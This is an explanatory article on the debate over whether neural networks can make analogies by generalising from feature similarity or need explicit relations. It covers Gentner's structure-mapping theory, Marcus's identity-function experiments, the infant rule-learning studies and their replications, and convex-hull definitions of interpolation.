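# Feature similarity and relational extrapolation in neural-network analogy-making

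## What do features, relations and analogy mean in this dispute?

An analogy is a similarity between two situations in how their parts are related, whatever the parts themselves are like. An atom looks nothing like the solar system, but in Rutherford's model a light body orbits a heavy one, as planets orbit the sun. Since the late 1980s, psychologists and computer scientists have argued over whether artificial neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples, can make analogies, and if so, how. These networks readily treat a new case like the familiar cases it resembles. Analogy seems to require something else, because its two sides may hardly resemble each other. Blank (1997), in *Learning to See Analogies*, addressed this problem with Analogator, a network that learned to make analogies from solved examples.

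### Connectionist networks

Cognitive scientists of the 1980s and 1990s called neural networks "connectionist networks". Such a network consists of simple units joined by weighted connections, and it stores what it learns in the weights. Each unit holds a number, called its activation. In the standard layout, an input layer takes in a coded description of the problem, an output layer produces the answer, and a hidden layer sits between them. A hidden or output unit multiplies each activation it receives by the weight of the connection, adds up the products, and maps the total σ to a value between 0 and 1, typically with the function f(σ) = 1/(1 + e^(−σ)).

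Training works by correcting errors. Blank gives the example of a network trained to add one to a three-digit binary number, so that the input 001 should yield 010. The weights start out random, and the first output might be 0.4, 0.6, 0.7. Subtracting these from the correct values gives errors of −0.4, 0.4 and −0.7. Back-propagation then calculates how much each weight contributed to the errors and adjusts it to reduce them. Training stops when the errors are small enough, after many passes through the examples.

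A network generalises if it also gives correct answers to inputs that were not in its training set. To test this, one can remove the pair 011 → 100 from the training set, train on the remaining pairs, and then present 011. The network may fail because its weights may handle each training pair separately, in a way that does not work for a new one. A network that does generalise uses regularities in the examples. The hidden layer matters here because it recodes every input as a new pattern of activation, and two inputs that look quite different on the input layer can have nearly the same pattern on the hidden layer. Much of the argument about analogy concerns this recoding.

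### Features and relations

A feature is a property of a single item, such as black or square, that the network's input encodes. A relation, such as above, same as or mother of, holds between two or more items. Features and relations tend to coincide in everyday life, but a puzzle from Blank's thesis separates them. One scene contains a black square and two white shapes, and a hand points to the black square. The other scene contains a black square, a black circle and a white circle. The task is to choose the object in the second scene that is "the same" as the one the hand points to.

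The answer is the black square if we go by features, because it matches the object under the hand perfectly. But that object is also the only one of its colour in its scene. In the other scene, the only object of its colour is the white circle, which has neither the colour nor the shape of the original. We can see this match only by comparing the white circle with its neighbours. Blank counts neither choice as wrong, though he remarks that many people find the white circle more natural once they have noticed the pattern.

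### Proportional analogy and structure-mapping

The oldest kind of analogy test uses a proportional analogy, which has four terms in the form "A is to B as C is to D". *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) cites an early experiment in which people would choose "fox" to complete "horse is to donkey as wolf is to what?", because a fox relates to a wolf roughly as a donkey relates to a horse. Horse and donkey form the source, the familiar side (some writers say "base"), and wolf and its missing partner form the target.

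The psychologist Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory is the most influential account of what passes from source to target in an analogy. In *Structure-Mapping*, Gentner (1983) points out that 3 : 6 :: 2 : 4 is no better an analogy than 3 : 6 :: 200 : 400, even though 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200. The quality of the analogy depends only on the shared relation, doubling, and not on how many features the two sides share.

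The theory treats knowledge as a set of statements about objects, sorted by how many objects each statement takes. LARGE(x) takes one, which makes it an attribute, Gentner's word for a feature. COLLIDE(x, y) takes two, which makes it a relation. To interpret an analogy, one pairs the objects of the source with those of the target, discards the attributes, and tries to carry the relations across. Relations are more likely to carry over if they belong to a connected system, in which higher-order relations such as "cause" link the lower ones. Gentner calls this preference systematicity. In the analogy between the solar system and the atom, the sun is paired with the nucleus and a planet with an electron, and the sun's yellowness is discarded. "More massive than" carries over but "hotter than" does not, even though both compare the sun with a planet, because mass helps explain the orbit and heat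 does not. These rules depend only on the form of the statements, so they should work the same way for any subject.

The same scheme separates analogy from other comparisons:

| Comparison | Shared attributes | Shared relations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal similarity | Many | Many | Another star system is like our solar system |
| Analogy | Few | Many | The atom is like our solar system |
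| Mere appearance | Many | Few | A sunflower looks like the sun |
| Anomaly | Few | Few | Coffee is like the solar system |

Gentner saw a continuum between literal similarity and analogy. When two situations share relations, the comparison becomes more literal the more attributes they also share. A correct answer to a problem near the literal end is therefore weak evidence that a network used relations, because matching features would have produced the same answer.

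### The relational shift in children

Children seem to find feature matches before relational ones. Gentner gave children and adults metaphors with two readings, such as "Plant stems are like drinking straws". *Analogy--Watershed or Waterloo?* (Gentner and Markman, 1992) reports that five- and six-year-olds took this to mean that both things are round and skinny. Nine- and ten-year-olds and adults could also see that reading, but they preferred the relational one, that both carry fluid from low places to high ones. Gentner called this change the relational shift.

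Richland, Morrison and Holyoak (2006), in *Children's Development of Analogical Reasoning*, used pairs of pictures to measure how strongly features influence children's analogies, in four age groups from three to fourteen. *Cognitive load and analogy making in children* describes one of the pairs. The first picture shows a dog chasing a cat. The second shows another chase, along with either a sitting cat that is not involved in the chase or an object that looks nothing like a cat. The child has to find what in the second picture corresponds to the fleeing cat in the first. On problems of this type, three- and four-year-olds were 15% less accurate when the look-alike was present. Children were also more likely to err by picking the distracting object than by getting the relation wrong.

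Psychologists disagree about what causes the shift. Gentner and co-workers (1995) modelled children's comparisons with the same matching program they used for adults, and concluded that the process stays the same while the child's knowledge of relations grows. Others point to weak inhibition: a small child may know the relation and still be unable to resist choosing the look-alike. Goswami rejected the shift, and Rattermann and Gentner (1998), in *More evidence for a relational shift in the development of analogy*, answered with a further experiment on causal relations. Even infants can pick up an abstract relation under the right conditions, as Gentner now accepts. Choosing the look-alike is therefore poor evidence that a child, or a network, doesn't grasp the relation.

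### Gentner and Markman's challenge

Gentner and Markman addressed their 1992 paper to people who build neural networks. They observed that networks had done well at recognising sensory patterns, but that the programs that had modelled the higher kinds of similarity were symbolic, meaning that they manipulate explicit statements like those above. They based their argument on how people judge similarity.

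The simplest evidence came from a task in which participants saw a picture of one shape above another and chose which of two candidates went with it. Candidate A also had one shape above another, while B had two shapes side by side. All ten participants chose A. They did so again when the shapes in A no longer resembled those in the original picture, so that only the relation matched. The sample was small, and Gentner and Markman offered the result only as a check on an intuition, but a different result seems very unlikely.

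In a second task, matching by features and matching by relations gave different answers. Each of two pictures showed a row of circles in order of size, and the largest circle in one was the same size as the middle circle in the other. When asked which circle went with that largest one, 91% of participants chose the circle of the same size. In another group, who first rated how similar the two pictures were, 61% chose the circle with the same place in the order. So adults, too, may match by appearance by default, but comparing the pictures as wholes was enough to make most of them match by relations instead. Participants could generally describe the other possible match when asked.

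Relations also guided what people inferred. In one experiment, participants read about creatures called Tams, which eat rocks, and about robots that gather data on planets. The robots' story left out two key facts from the Tams' story, but it included a matching cause for one of them. The Tams move on when they have used up the minerals in a rock, and the robots had used up the data on a planet. Participants then predicted any one new thing about the robots. Half predicted the fact with the matching cause, and 28% predicted the fact without one. Readers who had seen only the robots' story predicted either fact about 5% of the time.

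People also keep such matches consistent. Among participants who compared the Gulf War of 1991 with the Second World War, those who paired George Bush with Franklin Roosevelt nearly always paired the United States of 1991 with the United States of the 1940s. Those who paired Bush with Churchill paired the United States of 1991 with Britain.

Gentner and Markman concluded from this that a model must find both feature matches and relational matches and keep them apart, as people do, so training it to prefer one kind would not be enough. A symbolic program has an advantage here because it represents a scene in a form such as above(circle, triangle), which makes clear which object fills which place. A network represents the scene as a vector, a list of activations, and the natural way to compare two vectors is to measure how close they are. No network of the time had made closeness track similarity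 of structure, and Gentner and Markman were pessimistic that one could, partly because human similarity judgements had already proved a bad fit for geometric distance. They allowed that a network might succeed without displaying its structure openly, provided some process could take its representations apart and align them, a property they called functional alignability. All of their evidence concerns people, so it sets a standard for a model of human comparison but cannot show that a network would fail to learn to meet it.

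### Where a feature ends and a relation begins

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), from Douglas Hofstadter's research group at Indiana University, objected to programs that start from descriptions a researcher has written by hand. A prime example was the computer version of Gentner's structure-mapping theory. They argued that perceiving a situation cannot be separated from the rest of thinking about it, even in principle, so no separate module could supply finished descriptions for an analogy program to match.

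The three shapes in Blank's puzzle show what worried them. One can describe the scene as two black things next to a white thing, or as two circles next to a square. Choosing the first description nearly decides that the white circle is the odd one out, and choosing the second nearly decides that the square is. Whoever writes the description therefore leaves the program little of the analogy to make.

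Blank, whose work drew heavily on Hofstadter's, questioned several traditional assumptions, including the idea that objects, attributes and relations are distinctly different things. For example, five objects standing in a ring are in a relation, which a program might write as CIRCLE-OF with five places, while the round shape of a drawn circle is an attribute. A person can see the likeness, but a program that keeps the two types of statement apart has no way to match them.

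Gentner had already noticed the difficulty in 1983 and addressed it in footnotes. "Large" implicitly compares a thing with the standard for its kind, which makes it look like a relation, and a relation among three things can be logically rewritten as a property of one. She replied that the notation should follow how people think about a situation, not what is logically possible. In *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998) granted that the form can vary from one occasion to the next. For example, the same red ball may be represented as colour(ball) = red or red(ball), and the choice affects the comparison. They still held that perception and matching can alternate without being one indivisible process, and that it is useful to study matching by itself.

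The two camps are closer on encoding than their tone suggests. Both accept that the way a situation is encoded shapes the analogy found in it. If a network's input layer has a unit that switches on for "the only one of its colour", the puzzle of the black square becomes a matter of matching features. A claim that a network has grasped a relation therefore means little unless we know what its input units code.

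### The question and two answers

Blank described the problem using two terms from mathematics, interpolation and extrapolation. Networks generalise by interpolation, which roughly means that they need experience with similar cases, but many researchers see analogy as extrapolation, which goes beyond such cases. The question is whether a network that solves analogies is interpolating over features or extrapolating to relations.

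One answer is that a network can make analogies through ordinary generalisation by similarity, without a separate mechanism, if training leads its hidden layer to give similar patterns to situations that share a relation. Blank took a similar approach and looked for ways to reduce extrapolation to interpolation.

The other answer is that similarity is not enough for a network to apply a relation to items unlike any in training, however the network recodes its inputs. On this view, the network needs to represent the items separately from their roles in the relation, as above(circle, triangle) does. Gentner and Markman leaned toward this view, though they did not rule out that a network could succeed without such a representation.

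## How does a network generalise by feature similarity, and where does that stop?

Training helps a network handle a new input only if that input uses weights the training changed.

### From weight changes to similarity

Take a network with four input units, for black, white, square and circle, and one output unit that should switch on for a black square. It has no hidden layer. As before, the output unit turns the weighted sum σ of its input activations xᵢ into an output y = f(σ). If the correct output is t, training changes each weight wᵢ as follows:

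change in wᵢ = η × (t − y) × y(1 − y) × xᵢ

Here η is the learning rate, a constant that sets the step size. The error is t − y, and y(1 − y) is the slope of the function f at that point. The last factor, xᵢ, is the activation of the input unit. If that unit is off, xᵢ is zero and its weight doesn't change, however large the error.

If all the weights start at zero, every input produces an output of 0.5. We set η to 1 and present the black square once, with a correct output of 1. The error is 0.5 and the slope is 0.25, so the weights from "black" and "square" both rise by 0.125, while those from "white" and "circle" stay at zero. The black square now produces a total of 0.25 and an output of about 0.56. A black circle, which the network has never received, produces a total of 0.125 and an output of about 0.53, because it uses one of the two weights that rose. A white circle uses neither,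 so its output is still 0.5.

Longer training repeats this step many times. Each presentation of a training item adds some multiple of its input vector to the weights. If αₖ is the sum of those multiples for training item xₖ, the total for a new input z is

σ(z) = σ₀(z) + α₁(x₁ · z) + α₂(x₂ · z) + …

where σ₀(z) is the total that the starting weights would have produced. The dot product xₖ · z multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. For inputs made of zeros and ones, it counts the units that both inputs switch on. Apart from the starting weights, then, the prediction for z is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training items. A function that measures similarity for this purpose is a kernel. The dot product is the simplest one, and a different kernel K(xₖ, z) can take its place in the formula.

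With a hidden layer, the output unit's weights change in proportion to the hidden activations instead, so the overlap between the hidden patterns of two inputs matters too. Training also changes those patterns, and therefore the kernel. But the weights into the hidden layer still change only if they come from an input unit that is on.

### "Same" and "different" in one-hot code

Suppose we train a network to learn the relation "same" from four pairs of letters. AA and BB are labelled "same", and AB and BA are labelled "different". We then test it on CC and CD. The input uses a one-hot code, which has a separate unit for each letter in each position. AA switches on "A first" and "A second", and CD switches on "C first" and "D second".

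A network without a hidden layer can't learn even the four training pairs. AA and BB between them switch on exactly the same units as AB and BA do, so the two "same" totals must add up to as much as the two "different" totals. A kernel that works has to give two shared letters more than twice the weight of one, and squaring the overlap is enough. If we code "same" as 1 and "different" as −1, and set α to ½ for AA and BB and to −½ for AB and BA, we get these predictions:

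| Input | Overlap with AA | Overlap with BB | Overlap with AB | Overlap with BA | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½(4 + 0 − 1 − 1) = 1 |
| AB | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | ½(1 + 1 − 4 − 0) = −1 |
| CC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

BB and BA also get the correct outputs, 1 and −1. Both test pairs, CC and CD, get zero, and a more sophisticated kernel of this type would not separate them. Some kernels use the distance between two inputs instead of their overlap, but distance depends only on the overlap and the vectors' lengths. CC and CD each switch on two units, so they have the same length, and both lie at a distance of 2 from every training pair. Any predictor that works only from these similarities receives the same values for CC and CD, so it must give both the same answer and cannot be right for both.

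Even a pair with one familiar item, such as AC, gets zero, because it overlaps equally with AA, which is "same", and AB, which is "different".

CC and CD differ in whether their two letters match, and we can't find that out by comparing either pair with AA, BB, AB and BA. Later proofs deal with which networks can learn to compare the letters within a pair.

### Marcus's training space

In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (1998) used this limit to argue against the view that networks could explain thought and language without mental rules or variables. A variable is a placeholder, like the x in f(x) = x, that can stand for any item. People seem to use variables when they extend a relation to something new. For example, someone who first hears the name Dweezil as the subject of a sentence can immediately use it as the object of another.

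The argument depends on the training space, the set of inputs that one can build from feature values seen in training. "On" and "off" count as separate values of an input unit. If the training inputs are 101 and 011, then 111 lies inside the training space, because each digit was 1 in at least one training input. But 110 lies outside it, because the last digit was never 0. Marcus informally equates generalisation inside this space with interpolation and generalisation outside it with extrapolation. The same test can require either one, depending on how its items are encoded.

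Some impressive results of the time only required generalising within the space of features seen in training. Geoffrey Hinton's family-tree network learned 100 of 104 facts such as "Penny is the mother of Victoria", then got three of the remaining four right in one run and all four in another. Every person and relation in the test had an input unit that had been active during training, but a new family would have needed new units.

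Marcus used the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, to test whether networks could generalise outside their training space. The networks had ten input, ten hidden and ten output units, and the inputs were ten-digit binary numbers. Networks trained on all 1,024 numbers learned the task easily. Marcus then trained networks on even numbers only. A binary number is even if its last digit is 0, so the last input unit was never on during training, and every odd number lay outside the training space. Given ten ones, a network trained this way produced nine ones and a zero. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units or layers, or the order of the examples didn't help. People who see a short version of the problem consistently predict a row of ones, though Marcus had checked this only informally.

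Two properties of back-propagation, which Marcus calls input independence and output independence, explain the failure. Input independence, the rule described earlier, left the last input unit's weights at their random starting values because that unit was always off. Output independence means that the change in a weight into an output unit depends on that unit's own error and the activation it receives, not on the errors or weights of the other output units. Nine output units learned to copy their digits while the tenth learned to stay off, because its correct answer was always 0. Marcus acknowledges that this is a reasonable conclusion from the training data, but people draw a different one.

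Output independence holds strictly only for the last layer of weights. Errors from all the output units shape the hidden layer they share, so training one output can still affect another. Marcus explores this effect with a simple recurrent network, which receives a sentence one word at a time, keeps a copy of its previous hidden pattern as context, and predicts the next word. After training on "John loves Mary", "John loves Susan" and the same two sentences with Bill in place of John, such a network has nearly identical hidden patterns for John and Bill. When it received "John blickets", which contains a new verb, it activated both Mary and Susan to about 0.70, well above any other word.

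Further training gave evidence against reading this result as a grasp of grammar. When Marcus trained the network on "John blickets Susan", its activation of "Mary" after "John blickets" gradually fell. A person who hears that John blickets Susan doesn't become less willing to accept "John blickets Mary" as a sentence. The network had assigned the new input to a familiar category and produced the familiar outputs for it. This can't work for a function like identity, where each new input needs a new output. Another recurrent network, trained on sentences such as "a rose is a rose", failed to complete "a blicket is a" with "blicket". In some runs it activated "rose" or "tulip" instead, and in others it activated no word strongly.

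### Would more training or a better code help?

Marcus argued that more examples of the same kind would not have solved the problem, because a network could learn "an X is an X" for 999 words and still fail on the thousandth. Experience with the missing unit in another task didn't help either. Marcus first trained a network to copy all ten digits, so that every unit had been on, and then trained it to reverse the digits of even numbers. It did not extend reversal to odd numbers. People, however, need only two examples. If WXH becomes HXW and HKX becomes XKH, they infer that SOC becomes COS, and they can do the same with squiggles that aren't letters.

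A distributed code is a more promising remedy. It represents each item with several units, so a new item might consist entirely of familiar features. Marcus objected mainly that new items often bring new features, and that overlapping codes become ambiguous when a network has to output several items at once. Suppose Arthur is units 1 and 2, Victoria 3 and 4, Penny 1 and 3, and Mike 2 and 4. Then "Arthur and Victoria" switches on all four units, and so does "Penny and Mike". This is a problem for a network that has to list Penny's children, but it doesn't rule out a single new letter or syllable sharing units with old ones. How much a distributed code helps therefore depends on the items.

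Networks can still represent a rule. Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, gives the simplest example, a single input unit that can take any number as its activation, joined by a weight of 1 to a single output unit that passes on its total unchanged. This network copies every number, familiar or not. A network that spreads the possible values of a variable over many units can also represent identity if all its weights are right, but training on some of the values doesn't set the weights for the rest.

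Marcus counts a network that copies every input as an implementation of a rule rather than an alternative to rules. This makes it hard for any successful network to refute the claim that the mind uses rules. Marcus also claims that if each item has its own units and back-propagation adjusts each weight separately, the network does not extend a relation to items whose units were off throughout training. This claim about learning is easier to test, and it is well supported for the networks Marcus studied.

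### The infant experiments

Marcus argued that even infants can do what these networks could not. In *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants*, Marcus and colleagues (1999) played each infant about two minutes of three-syllable "sentences" that all followed one pattern. In the first experiment, half of the infants heard ABA sentences such as "ga ti ga", and the other half heard ABB sentences such as "ga ti ti". Each infant heard sixteen different sentences, three times each.

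The test sentences used only new syllables. Half followed the familiar pattern and half the unfamiliar one, so an infant who had heard ABA sentences might hear "wo fe wo" on one trial and "wo fe fe" on another. A light flashed next to the loudspeaker, and the sentence repeated until the infant had looked away for two seconds or until 15 seconds had passed. Infants in such experiments often look longer when they hear something unexpected, so longer looking during the unfamiliar pattern would suggest that they had learned the familiar one.

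| Experiment | Patterns | Looking time, familiar pattern | Looking time, unfamiliar pattern | Infants who looked longer for the unfamiliar pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABA and ABB | 6.3 s | 9.0 s | 15 of 16 |
| 2 | ABA and ABB, with sounds controlled | 5.6 s | 7.35 s | 15 of 16 |
| 3 | AAB and ABB, with sounds controlled | 6.4 s | 8.5 s | 16 of 16 |

The second and third experiments ruled out simpler explanations. In the first experiment, some training sentences had the same sequence of voiced and unvoiced consonants as the test sentences. Both "ga ti ga" and "wo fe wo", for example, have a voiced consonant, then an unvoiced one, then a voiced one, so an infant might have learned that sequence and nothing about repetition. In the second experiment, every consonant in training was voiced, so the infants couldn't learn from training how voiced and unvoiced consonants should alternate.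 The third compared two patterns that both contain an immediate repetition, so the infants couldn't succeed just by noticing that one was present.

A simple recurrent network failed to distinguish the two kinds of test sentence in simulations. Marcus and colleagues concluded that infants have at least two ways of learning, one that tracks statistics, such as which syllable tends to follow which, and another that extracts rules over variables, such as "the first item is the same as the third".

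Larger studies have cast doubt on the infant result. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, repeated the second experiment with the original syllables and 96 infants in four Dutch laboratories. The infants looked for an average of 6.52 seconds during the familiar pattern and 6.60 seconds during the unfamiliar one. The data were about three times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. The syllables were synthetic English, which may have sounded strange to Dutch infants, and two of the laboratories had technical faults.

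Those excuses hardly apply to *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambașu and colleagues, 2025), a much bigger project that tested 839 infants aged five to twelve months in 30 laboratories, with a similar but not identical design. It found strong evidence of no effect, and 30 of its 31 samples showed no sign of rule learning. An earlier meta-analysis of more than 60 experiments had found an effect overall but also, as Geambașu and colleagues point out, signs that failed experiments were going unpublished.

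The 1999 experiments are therefore weak evidence about what infants can do. This weakens the argument about networks less than one might expect, since adults can turn SOC into COS.

### Overlap inside the learner

In 1999 the critics accepted the infants' behaviour but disputed what followed from it. The connectionists James McClelland and David Plaut agreed with Marcus that a network generalises to a new input only if that input's representation overlaps with those of the training inputs. But they argued that the overlap can arise in the learner's internal representations, which learning can shape, and doesn't have to be in the raw input. A seven-month-old has heard months of speech and may well have built up representations in which "wo" and "ga" have something in common.

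McClelland and Plaut suggested several ways this might happen. Hearing might code the loudness of each syllable relative to its neighbours. A training sentence that runs "very loud, loud, loud" and a test sentence that runs "medium, soft, soft" would then have the same code, "louder, softer, softer", even though every syllable in the first is louder than any in the second. Or perception might register whether a syllable is the same as the one before it. AAB would become "same, different" and ABB would become "different, same", whatever the syllables were, and ordinary statistical learning could then pick up either pattern. They argued that the experiments couldn't distinguish these proposals from rule learning, but did not claim that any one of them was correct.

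Adding two input units, one for "same as the previous item" and one for "different from the previous item", would solve our letter problem, because CC would then overlap with AA and BB, and CD with AB and BA. But these units turn the relation into a feature, and something would still have to compute that feature for letters or syllables the learner had never met. Marcus and colleagues argued that this takes a mechanism that stores the first item and compares the next one with it, which most network models of language lacked. McClelland and Plaut replied, in effect, that a rule learner needs the same information, since it can't discover that two items must match unless it can detect when they do. Both points seem right. Overlap in internal representations can let a network extend a relation to new items, but it doesn't explain how a network that starts without a way to compare items would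 acquire one.

Other connectionists answered with working networks. In *Networks are not 'hidden rules'*, Seidenberg and Elman (1999) defended a network that had learned to classify syllable sequences and could generalise to new syllables. During training, it received an external signal marking which sequences fitted the pattern. Marcus objected that they had hidden the rule in that signal, because whatever produced it had to check whether two syllables were the same. Seidenberg and Elman replied that a network doesn't acquire a rule merely because someone uses one to give it feedback. The signal is a problem if the network is meant to model infants, who received no feedback, but Seidenberg and Elman said the network was not an account of how babies learn. The signal matters less for generalisation, since labels on the training sequences don't by themselves determine how the network handles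 new syllables.

In the same exchange, Morten Christiansen and Suzanne Curtin reported that a simple recurrent network built to divide speech into words could reproduce the infants' preference. The network coded speech by phonetic features, so new syllables shared features with old ones. It found the words slightly better in sentences with the unfamiliar pattern (80%, compared with 75% for the familiar one). Marcus replied that the difference was small and that Christiansen and Curtin had not shown it to be statistically significant.

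### Phillips's objections

The computer scientist Steven Phillips examined more closely what learned similarity could and couldn't do. In *Are feedforward and recurrent networks systematic?*, he had first looked at networks that used a one-hot code, so that no two items were similar at the start. He trained them on ordered pairs drawn from five items, with one item never appearing in second place, and tested whether they could handle that item there.

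A simple recurrent network repeated the new pairs back perfectly after 200 training examples. After 50, its strongest output for the held-out item was right 76% of the time. The network received the two items one after the other through the same input units, so it could use the same weights for an item in either position. In a standard network with separate units for each position, what the network learns about an item in the first position has no effect on the output unit for that item in the second.

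The recurrent network failed when it had to retrieve either the first or the second item on request. With 10 or 20 hidden units, it did not retrieve the held-out item from second place in any run. Phillips showed that this task needs different hidden weights for the two places, and training gave the network no information about how to set the second-place weights for that item. Sharing weights can therefore help a network generalise an item to a new position, but only in tasks where the same weights work for both positions.

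This left connectionists either to build networks that succeed with a one-hot code or to explain how items come to have similar representations before the task begins. Phillips (2000), in *Constituent similarity and systematicity*, tested the second option on an easy inference, that if John painted the chair red, the chair is red. A network that has already learned colour words in similar contexts will have similar hidden patterns for them, so after training on the inference with some colours, it can also answer correctly for others, such as green or blue.

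But people also answer correctly if John painted the chair mango, even though most of us learned "mango" as the name of a fruit. One could reply that fruits and colours are both things we name, so the words share a broader context. Phillips then tries "aka", the Japanese for red, which means nothing to most English speakers. One could reply that its letters are familiar, but Phillips argues that in that case a network would first need training on other meaningless words in the same position, whereas a person needs none. These objections depend on how much earlier training one can plausibly assume, so they are somewhat weaker against a network with very broad experience.

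Phillips had another argument, which more experience would not answer. In a transverse patterning problem, three shapes predict each other in a cycle, so that A predicts B, B predicts C, and C predicts A. Someone who has worked through a few such problems should need only one pair from a new problem to work out the rest. Suppose a triangle predicts a square. The square then predicts the third shape, whether that is a circle or a pentagon. The similarity between triangle and square is the same in both cases, so it can't determine the answer.

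Phillips had no direct data on how people carry this structure from one problem to the next, so he relied on experiments by Graeme Halford and co-workers with a more complex one. Participants learned how four meaningless strings and two shapes combined to predict other strings. Each new problem used new strings and shapes in the same arrangement. By the fourth problem, after seeing two of the eight combinations, all participants could predict the other six.

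Phillips concluded that networks must represent relations explicitly, separately from the items they relate, and applied the argument to all networks that generalise by similarity and keep their weights fixed during the test. That seems too broad, because the argument works against similarity between single shapes. A network that receives the whole problem, including the third shape and the solved pair, could compare it with whole problems from its training, and the third shape would then affect the answer. Its hidden layer would still have to produce similar patterns for problems that share a structure but no shapes.

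## How can a test tell interpolation from extrapolation?

Researchers use "interpolation" and "extrapolation" in several senses, and a test item can count as interpolation in one sense and extrapolation in another.

### What the two words can mean

Suppose we train a network on three rectangles, measuring 1 × 1, 5 × 1 and 1 × 5 centimetres, and code each one by its width and height. There are three common ways to decide whether a new rectangle lies within the region these three cover.

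- **Convex hull.** The hull of a set of points contains every weighted average of them, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. For our rectangles it is a triangle. The 2 × 2 rectangle lies inside it, because it is half of 1 × 1 plus a quarter each of 5 × 1 and 1 × 5.
- **Range of each feature.** Width and height both ran from 1 to 5 in training, so any rectangle with sides between 1 and 5 is in range.
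- **Combination of seen values.** A 5 × 5 rectangle is new, but the network has met both a width of 5 and a height of 5. Marcus's training space uses this sense.

| New rectangle | Inside the hull? | Inside both ranges? | Built from seen values? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 × 4 | No | Yes | No |
| 5 × 5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 7 × 1 | No | No | No |

The other three senses concern symbols, relations and domains. In a one-hot code, symbols have no scale, so the digit 3 is as far from 2 as it is from 9. In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2024) use templates to define a test for unseen symbols. In the letter problem with CC and CD, for example, the templates are αα for "same" and αβ for "different", where α and β stand for any two different symbols. To pass, a network must be right about every string that fits a template,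 whether or not its symbols appeared in training.

An unseen relation is one that no training problem used. If a network has trained on doubling and on adding one, we could test it on tripling by giving it 2 : 6 and 3 : 9 and asking what goes with 5. The answer is 15. We need both solved pairs because 2 : 6 alone could also mean "add four". Solving this problem could still be interpolation if training included doubling and quadrupling, because tripling lies between them.

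A test with an unseen domain applies a familiar relation to a new kind of property. For example, a network might learn progression from pictures with one, two and three shapes, then be tested on shapes that are 20%, 40% and 60% grey. In *Learning to Make Analogies by Contrasting Abstract Relational Structure*, Hill, Santoro and colleagues (2019) ran such a test by keeping two of seven domains, line type and shape colour, out of training. They acknowledged that the network might process shape colour with the detectors it had developed for line colour. So a new domain can still share features with the old ones.

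### The convex-hull argument

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) adopted the hull definition in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* and argued that a new point almost never falls inside the hull when there are more than about 100 dimensions.

To see why, suppose we have 999 training points with independent features, and a new point from the same distribution. On any one feature, the new point is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 values, so it has a 2 in 1,000 chance of being the lowest or the highest. With d features, the chance that it falls within the training range on every feature is 0.998 to the power d, which is 82% for 100 features but only 14% for 1,000. Lying inside the hull is even less likely, because the new point must not lie beyond the training points in any direction. The 5 × 5 rectangle is within both ranges but lies beyond the training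 points diagonally.

Balestriero and co-workers cite an exact result for points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost certainly lies inside the convex hull of the training points if there are more than 2^(d/2)/d of them, and almost certainly outside if there are fewer. This threshold is about 11 trillion points at 100 dimensions, and a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 dimensions.

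Real images are not spread evenly through a ball, and one might hope that a trained network would arrange them more compactly. Balestriero and colleagues therefore ran three image collections through a trained network that represents each image with 512 numbers. They picked some of those numbers at random and counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images:

| Images | 10 dimensions | 20 dimensions | 30 dimensions |
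|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Networks classify new images of these kinds well, so a case can't be hard just because it lies outside the hull. Balestriero and co-workers concluded that the hull definition is a poor indicator of how well a network generalises and called for a better definition.

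Binary codes also show, without any experiment, that success outside the hull of the training inputs is not evidence that a network uses relations. A corner of a cube is never an average of the other corners, so every new binary input lies outside the hull. This includes 111 after training on 101 and 011, even though 111 is inside Marcus's training space.

### Near in one representation, far in another

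A test point's distance from the convex hull of the training data may matter more than whether it lies outside the hull. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) found that every test image in one of the CIFAR collections lay outside the hull of the training images, but that the extent of extrapolation was only about 27% of the hull's diameter.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, argued that Balestriero and co-workers had measured the hull in the wrong space. For example, two neurons might respond most strongly to different positions along a line. A test position between two training positions is inside their hull on the line. But if we plot the two neurons' activities against each other, the line becomes a curve, and the test position no longer lies on the straight segment between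 the training positions.

To look for such a hidden space, Bonnasse-Gahot trained networks to classify images and compressed the activity of their last hidden layer from 128 units. Four or eight numbers were enough to preserve the networks' accuracy, and in that smaller space most test images lay inside the hull. But compression can create this effect by itself. Balestriero and co-workers had shown that common methods of reducing dimensions make some corners of a cube appear to lie inside the hull of the others. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check only partly addresses this problem, because a compressed code can preserve an image's category but lose its position relative to the hull.

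With 16 numbers, about half the test images lay outside the hull, so Bonnasse-Gahot could compare being inside the hull with distance to the nearest training image. Distance predicted correct classification better. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a kernel that compares how two inputs would change the network's weights. A network trained on handwritten digits did better on printed digits when they were more similar to the training digits by this measure.

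Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, thinks both sides are probably right. Most predictions are extrapolation relative to the hull of the inputs, but close to interpolation on the lower-dimensional surface where natural data tend to lie. This seems correct, so a claim about interpolation is incomplete unless it specifies the representation.

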